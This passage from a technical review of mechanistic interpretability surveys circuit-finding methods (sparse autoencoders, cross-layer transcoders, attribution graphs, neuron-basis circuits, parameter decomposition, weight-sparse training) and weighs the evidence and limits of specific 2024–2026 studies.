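| Stop early layers from reading the second skill's keys | no case restored out of 22 |
| Stop all layers from reading those keys | first skill still lost in 22 of 22 cases |
| Search single sites in the 7-billion-parameter model | success in 1 of 8 cases, where the researchers required 4 |

Copying in a state from a successful run often helped, but the site where this worked varied from case to case, so the experiment didn't reveal a shared fault. Like any denoising experiment, it also doesn't show that the original error arose at that site. Blocking the second skill's keys leaves a gap in the positions the model can read. A gap alone suppresses many skills, so this test can't separate the effect of the second skill's content from the effect of the space it takes up.

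The wrong answers didn't point to a single cause either. With digits, the output matched the answer from the second skill alone more often than the answer from the first, but it usually matched neither. With records, the first edit survived more often than the second. The failure may come from many interactions, or from sites the researchers didn't test.

### Does training keep circuits apart?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should favour solutions in which unrelated circuits hardly interact. For example, if the same MLP block contained a circuit that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and another that does arithmetic with months, interference between them could make the model get both tasks wrong, which training would penalise. Most interactions would therefore occur within small groups of related parts, apart from a few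 parts that are active on nearly every input.

If that is right, large networks should be much easier to study than the number of possible pairs suggests. The researchers made a first check on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whose weight matrices they had split into simple parts. For each pair of parts in an MLP block, they multiplied two quantities:

- weight overlap: how strongly both parts connect to the same neurons
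- activation overlap: how strongly both are active on the same tokens

The score between one part and another is their weight overlap multiplied by their activation overlap, each measured relative to the first part's overlap with itself. A score of 1 means that the other part matters to the first about as much as the first matters to itself. If the weight overlap is 0.5 and the activation overlap is 0.1, the score is 0.05.

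In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many high scores were between parts of the same larger component or involved a few parts that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which the researchers think may mean their method split that layer badly. They call the investigation very preliminary. The score also doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output.

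The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues offers some support. It has many harmful weights, but they are weak, as one would expect if training removes interference in proportion to the damage it does. However, those weights are direct connections, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues study interference between circuits that share neurons.

The argument also applies only to combinations that occur in training, since training doesn't penalize interference in other combinations. Consistent with this, the soft prompts combined well with the operations and partners used in their training but badly with new ones. A circuit's interactions on ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to how it interacts on an unusual prompt that also activates a circuit it rarely runs with.

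Training does not have to eliminate competition between circuits, because the loss depends only on the final prediction. A circuit can keep producing the wrong answer as long as others reliably outweigh it, as the methionine circuit seems to do at later positions.

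## Do learned features make large circuits readable?

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks is hard to read because each part does several unrelated jobs. Finding that an MLP block matters doesn't show which of its jobs contributes to the behaviour. Single neurons are smaller, but they often do several jobs too, because of superposition. Many researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's internal values as features, and draw circuits between those features.

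### Three kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector h from inside the model in two steps:

- z = σ(Eh + b)
- ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E turns h into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder D adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild h. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary and label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

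An SAE stands in for a value at one point in the network, not for a calculation. Suppose there is one SAE before an MLP block and another after it. To learn which features in the first produce a given feature in the second, a researcher still has to patch or take gradients through the block's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the block itself. It reads the block's input x and predicts its output y:

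- z = σ(Ex + b)
- ŷ = Dz + c

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) stands in for all the MLP blocks together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, i, and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

- zᵢ = σ(Eᵢxᵢ)
- ŷⱼ = sum over all layers i ≤ j of Dᵢⱼzᵢ

This shortens the path from input to output, because a model often keeps the same concept active through many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the CLT's path had Copenhagen features only in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers, which the CLT's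 graph doesn't show.

### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes as one of the first methods for finding circuits made of SAE features. The method places an SAE after every attention layer and MLP block and on the residual stream at every layer, estimates each feature's effect with integrated gradients, and keeps the features whose effect is above a threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) connected SAE features in GPT-2 by writing the residual stream as a sum of features from earlier parts of the model.

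SAEs don't rebuild their input exactly, and the combined errors of so many SAEs would ruin the model's output. Marks and colleagues therefore added each SAE's error back as an extra node, which nobody can interpret. These error nodes can make a bad SAE look good, because the less it reconstructs, the more information passes through its error node and the fewer features the circuit seems to need. The method worked on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but an 80-layer model would need 240 SAEs.

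### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The study used a CLT with 30 million features. One of its prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph helps test whether the model does the same.

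The procedure is as follows:

1. Replace the output of every MLP block with the CLT's reconstruction. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and hold its attention weights and rescaling factors constant at the values from that run.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error node that contains whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
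5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role into supernodes, and label them.
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The first step alone isn't accurate enough. In the 18-layer model, the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only on the prompt for which the errors were measured, so the match isn't evidence that the features describe the model's real mechanism.

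Freezing attention and rescaling makes the edges simple. If a source feature s has activation aₛ, its edge to a target t is:

- edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the function σ is applied, so they fully explain why it is active, except that some come from error nodes.

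Pruning has to count indirect effects as well as direct ones. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and divides by the total for its target, so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In an invented example, "Austin" receives 0.5 of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 0.3 from Texas and 0.2 from Dallas. "Say Austin" receives 0.6 from Texas, and Texas receives 0.9 from Dallas. The influence of Texas on the answer is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and that of Dallas is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If A is the table of these shares, one formula gives the sum over paths of every length:

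- B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that supply about 80% of the total influence and then the edges that supply about 98% of what remains. This removes roughly nine nodes in ten and leaves one edge in 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers also group features by hand. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for completing the acronym, so the researchers group the three features into one supernode.

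For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph has the expected two steps. Dallas features activate Texas features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin". Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

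| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit Dallas | Texas features become weaker, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes weaker and Texas hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace Texas with California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. This last test is the most convincing because the graph predicts a particular new answer and the model gives it. The test shows that the model can use the Texas step, but it doesn't measure how much of the normal answer comes from that step rather than from the shortcut.

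The effects on other features are weaker evidence. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues have to choose a layer at which the intervention ends. They fix the MLP outputs up to that layer in advance, which guarantees that the direct effects agree with the graph. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed too little. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

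Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts in the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They separately made the same small changes to the original model and to its replacement. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which fell with every layer after that. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

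### How often does a graph help?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

When the method worked, a trained person could spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it by intervention could take longer. The method is much faster than finding a circuit by hand from scratch, but these times are for a single prompt.

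The failures have several causes:

| What the graph misses | Example |
|---|---|
| Why a head attends where it does | In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to how the model knew that 1945 was correct |
| What the CLT can't reconstruct | For a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes |
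| Features that something has switched off | Familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, but the graph includes only active features |
| One concept divided among many features | On twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active every time |

The first gap is serious because the IOI circuit and induction heads both depend on how heads come to attend to particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku should predict "Sally" after "Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source program for training CLTs, still lists attention as future work.

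The human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Labels for a topic such as refusal can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

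Several projects now automate the grouping, for which Ameisen and colleagues had found no adequate algorithm. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output, and separates features with opposite effects. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labels, but it covers only 15 graphs from one model and ignores each feature's layer, position and connections. Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has the best-tested labels. It uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to short prompts about a chosen concept. In 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo found the effects the labels predicted in all four areas of factual knowledge tested. These methods save labour on graphs that already contain the mechanism, but they can't restore what the CLT or the frozen attention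 left out.

### Why one graph is not a global account

The graph for Dallas doesn't show what the same features do in other sentences. One of its Texas features, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the Dallas prompt but may matter a lot in other prompts. The model might also use different features for the same step in another prompt about state capitals.

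In principle, a CLT can also describe a model's circuits across all prompts. Part of each edge is a fixed virtual weight multiplied by the source feature's activation. The rest passes through attention heads and changes with the prompt. A researcher could map only the fixed weights, but there are far too many. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features across 17 layers, which makes about 47 trillion pairs of features in different layers.

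Many of these weights are probably interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that appear in graphs for addition and recorded which other features were active at the same time over about 150 million tokens. Even among the most positive 0.0001% of weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. These weights had no effect on the text tested, though they might matter on rarer text.

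To filter out unused connections, the researchers multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

- adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target. The result is zero if the two are never active together, however large V is. For a feature that promotes the names of games, sorting connections this way gave a much more sensible list than sorting by V alone. But the formula can make a tiny weight look important because its features often occur together. It also removes a connection that always keeps the target switched off, because those two features are never active together.

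The global approach worked best on a narrow subject. When the researchers kept only the features active on two-digit addition, most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promoted a feature for numbers that end in 5. But someone has to choose the subject first, so this doesn't produce a map of the whole model.

### What replaces the cost of patching?

An attribution graph needs no separate patch for each edge, but somebody has to train the dictionary first. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for two Gemma 2 models, and Draye and colleagues reported an actual run on Llama 3.2:

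| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

The estimate for the largest model is 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 70 times the compute of the exact edge sweep calculated earlier for a model with 8 billion parameters. But a dictionary can be used for any prompt, while a sweep covers one behaviour. The dictionary requires less compute only if researchers study many behaviours or need features rather than heads.

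Memory and storage needs also grow quickly, because each CLT feature needs a separate direction for every later layer. By the equation above, the CLT for the 1-billion-parameter Llama has about 20 billion parameters. The CLT's training data took up about 20 terabytes before Draye and colleagues compressed it to about 4.

Building each new graph also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of active features because each feature needs a backward pass. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 passes. Researchers can reduce this number by following only the most influential features back from the output.

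Learned features still leave part of the model unexplained. The 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. Larger dictionaries lower the error, but they also divide concepts into narrower features. In the 18-layer model, the largest dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions. More features may therefore make a graph more complete without making it easier to read.

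### A few autoencoders in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reduces training compute by using only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Later layers receive all their input through this stream, so these four points are enough to show what information the model carries forward. A learned mask then selects the features needed for a task, without using error nodes.

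One of the circuits had fewer than 20 features and a faithfulness of 95%. Another helped the researchers predict an error in Gemma's output. When Gemma looks up a name in a Python dictionary, it should return the matching value, or an error message if the name isn't one of the keys. The circuit relied on features that detect any repeated word, so the researchers guessed that a name stored as a value would cause the model to make a mistake. They built a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, then looked up "Ethan". The correct output was an error message, but the model gave only 8% probability to the start of one and 66% to a number.

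This shows what the circuit is good for, but the method can't show where or how the model computes anything between the four points. It is also poorly suited to some tasks, such as IOI, where the circuits became large because every name needs its own feature in all four SAEs, even if the layers between them only pass the name along.

### Regression instead of intervention

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, looks for connections in recorded activations without changing anything. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ contain the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer over many inputs, the method chooses the table of connections A that minimises:

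- ‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term measures how badly the earlier features predict the later ones. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the connections, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

On 17 test cases from InterpBench, the small transformers with built-in circuits, CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case and EAP-IG took 49.1. These circuits were made of the models' ordinary parts, not learned features, so the test provides little evidence about feature circuits in a language model.

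There is less evidence about features. Yin and colleagues traced a circuit through several layers only in GPT-2 small, using sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Some connections were sensible, but one linked hunger and thirst to words that end in "-self", probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Regression can't distinguish such a coincidence from a real influence. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the connections as exact causal effects.

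They also applied CircuitLasso to Gemma-2-9B, to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. It took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a patching method by Marks and colleagues, and was slightly more accurate. But the experiment ranked features at only one layer, so it doesn't show that CircuitLasso can find a circuit in a model this size. The times also exclude training the SAEs, which other researchers had already done.

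### Grouping a graph level by level

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports the largest feature circuits of this kind, in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method groups strongly connected features into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. A graph neural network then selects promising clusters at each level, starting with the largest, so the search can skip most individual features. For addition modulo 113, the paper reports a 347-node circuit that preserved 82% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

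The idea is reasonable, but the figures are poorly supported:

- The abstract gives 91% for modular arithmetic, which matches the result for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, not 70 billion.
- The search in the largest model took 28,400 seconds (about 8 hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another.
- The 82% is a ratio of two accuracies, and the paper never gives the full model's. A circuit with 41% accuracy would get the same score if the model had only 50%.
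- The paper lists a four-hour exhaustive search on GPT-2 small. Even 100 candidate features have about 10³⁰ subsets, so the search can't have been exhaustive.
- It describes features with frequencies that correspond to the divisors of 113, which is a prime number.

The "transcoders" are also trained to reconstruct their input, which makes them autoencoders. The code is available only on request. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is not good evidence that feature circuits can be found in a 70-billion-parameter model.

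### Do features recover a known mechanism?

These tests don't show whether a CLT describes a mechanism the same way a careful manual study does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* made this comparison for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The original study had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then tested the most influential features on every other starting year in the century.

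The graph led quickly to features that promote larger numbers, without the specially designed experiments of the original study, but the overall picture was less clear. Some of the strongest features promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, so it resembled an entry in a table more than a general comparison. One promoted even numbers after odd years, and one promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

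Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have introduced some of these distractions, and that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The CLT may also have learned to imitate a general comparison with many narrow rules. Each node in the graph would then be readable, but the graph would misrepresent how the model compares two numbers.

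## Can circuits be read from neurons and weights directly?

Learned dictionaries take a lot of compute to train and leave part of a model unexplained, so several groups have gone back to working directly with neurons and weights. Some draw circuits between individual MLP neurons. Others split the weights into simpler pieces, or train new models in which most weights are zero.

### Before or after the output projection

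An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B first computes 14,336 activations per token, one for each neuron. A matrix called the output projection then mixes these into the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between learned features and neurons treated these 4,096 outputs as the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activations instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

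They think the difference comes from the block's nonlinear function, which acts on each activation separately. This makes training more likely to produce individual activations with distinct roles, while nothing similar applies to individual outputs. Suppose a block has two neurons, a and b, and its two outputs are a + b and a − b. If only a matters to a task, a circuit of neurons needs one node, but a circuit of outputs needs two. In a real model, one neuron can change thousands of outputs.

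The main test was subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers" continues with "like" or "likes". It had three steps:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, using 300 pairs of prompts.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest effects and set the others to their average values.
3. Measure faithfulness on 40 other pairs. Then ablate the circuit itself and check that little of the behaviour remains.

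Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones in the backward pass, removed this difference. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave almost perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every position. Neurons also did well when the researchers searched for the circuit without corrupted prompts, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious matched prompt.

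The 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the circuit leaves out the attention heads, which keep running. A person might be able to read a list of 200 neurons, but there are far too many edges between neurons to read. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges between them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin without a dictionary

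Lindsey and colleagues needed a dictionary of 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues studied the same task in the neurons of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens.

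The researchers picked out 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups could change the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the state group had no such effect.

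Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions similar to this prompt. This neuron is an exception to the finding that few neurons recur across examples of a task.

The interventions are better evidence than the match with Claude's graph. The 23 neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense, so some agreement with the graph was likely. The labels are also loose, since one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston. Like attribution graphs, the method can't explain why an attention head attends where it does. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

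### Did researchers misread neurons?

A small set of important neurons is readable only if each neuron has an understandable function. The usual objection is that single neurons respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity that researchers usually explain by superposition. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was mostly wrong. He works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects.

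The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image recognition model, that responded to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both have in common. Cammarata also retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

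For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count "poles", meaning that a neuron's positive and negative activations are separate items:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood

By comparison, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata attributes the change to both better tools and newer models.

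Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The history makes the connection clear, but the explanation depends heavily on what counts as related, and a researcher who looks long enough can often find some link between two inputs. Cammarata concedes that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with the definition of "one thing", and warns against treating them as precise.

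Stanford University researcher Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's objection is about how much of a model anyone can explain, and that share can be tiny even if most single neurons have a clear function.

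### Descriptions that make predictions

A description is more convincing if it predicts something its writer hadn't seen. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran this kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of its experts for each token.

For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with a different function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Modes are a better test of whether a neuron has one role than how similar its inputs look, because a neuron can serve the same function across varied text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

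AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language. The study tested these descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy, compared with random text |
| Predict its activation at each token and put the predictions into the model | repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
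| Write new text that activates it | stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even the rough description "places in America" would separate its passages from most random text. Passages about Wyoming would make a harder comparison. The second test is more demanding because it requires activations that the rest of the model can use. But the 73% figure applies to strong activations, and the descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker.

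The study justifies this focus with an ablation in which setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. At least in this model, performance therefore depends mostly on the strong activations.

### How many neurons does a larger model need?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. These are the results for models without experts:

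| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that someone would have to understand fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The total number of neurons grew much faster than this share fell, so the number of neurons to understand still rose. Part of that increase may come from the test, since its allowance is 2.9% of the model's loss, which is a smaller amount for larger models because their loss is lower.

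The study also found that the Goodfire figure left out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. When the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which assigns each token to experts. A neuron that receives only tokens from computer code, for example, has little chance to respond to poetry. Neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. The researchers had not yet checked whether this holds in the model that Goodfire used.

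These numbers are much larger than the 257 neurons in the Texas circuit because this test requires preserving the quality of every prediction on ordinary text, while a circuit only has to preserve one answer.

### What a neuron adds

Many different inputs can activate a neuron, but it always writes along the same direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme.

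One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. An existing description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

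- A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

The first finding covers only the jobs a neuron does at once. A neuron could have one job in cooking recipes and an unrelated one in legal contracts without ever doing both on the same token. The 1% therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which covers all of a neuron's jobs. But the 1% is more useful for tracing a circuit on one prompt, because it measures how often a neuron's contribution to that prompt would be ambiguous.

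### From neurons to connections

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP blocks have neurons, so information there needs more compression. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

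This would give researchers clear nodes, but the edges between them would remain unclear. Neurons connect through the residual stream, so overlapping directions would still create interference weights between unrelated neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token, which makes about 40 billion pairs. A good description of every neuron wouldn't show which pairs matter or how thousands of small contributions combine into an answer, and it wouldn't cover attention.

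### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition treats attention and MLP blocks in the same way, because both use weight matrices. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

- W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of a weight matrix reads the input along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows mechanisms to use overlapping directions. These pieces are parts of the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder learns a different function that imitates the block.

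Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the training objective has to choose between them. It has four aims:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights. Any remainder becomes an extra piece, and training penalises its size.
2. As few pieces as possible are necessary on any one input.
3. The model's output survives the removal of unnecessary pieces in every combination, including partial removal.
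4. Each piece is simple, which the form UVᵀ guarantees.

The third aim is stricter than an ordinary test of faithfulness, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose two supposedly unnecessary pieces contribute +5 and −5 to some value. Removing both changes nothing, so the ordinary test misses them, but removing only the first changes the value by 5.

An earlier version of the method shrank unnecessary pieces by random amounts. In this example, if each piece independently keeps a random fraction of its strength between 0 and 1, the average change is only about 1.7. VPD instead searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. It can't test every combination, so the result is strong evidence but not proof.

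In the researchers' 67-million-parameter model, the pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. They balanced accuracy against the number of pieces in use better than transcoders did, and they were less likely to split one concept into several narrow ones.

The results on attention address a gap left by dictionaries. Most attention pieces spanned several heads, so the head wasn't the natural unit. One piece of the query weights was active on certain forms of "to be" and, together with a piece of the key weights, detected phrases in which one of those forms follows "it". The researchers also traced circuits for choosing "his" or "her" and for closing brackets. As a proof of concept, they manually rewrote the part of the model that predicts emotions.

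Linsefors, who worked on VPD, points out that the method found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the model had packed many extra mechanisms into its neurons, one would expect more pieces. The evidence comes from one model about half the size of GPT-2 small, and it is unknown whether the method works on a model a thousand times larger.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

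Another approach is to change how the model learns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one task over many neurons.

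The researchers then found circuits for simple tasks by removing as many nodes as possible while keeping performance above a fixed level. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a string of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first MLP block detects any quotation mark.
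2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

This explains both the attention and the information it moves, using two neurons and one head. No circuit described so far from an ordinary language model is as easy to follow from beginning to end.

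Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The circuits in a sparse model also explain only that model, not the ones people already use. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to match the internal values of an ordinary model, which might make the sparse circuits useful for explaining the ordinary model.

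### Is full reverse-engineering still the goal?

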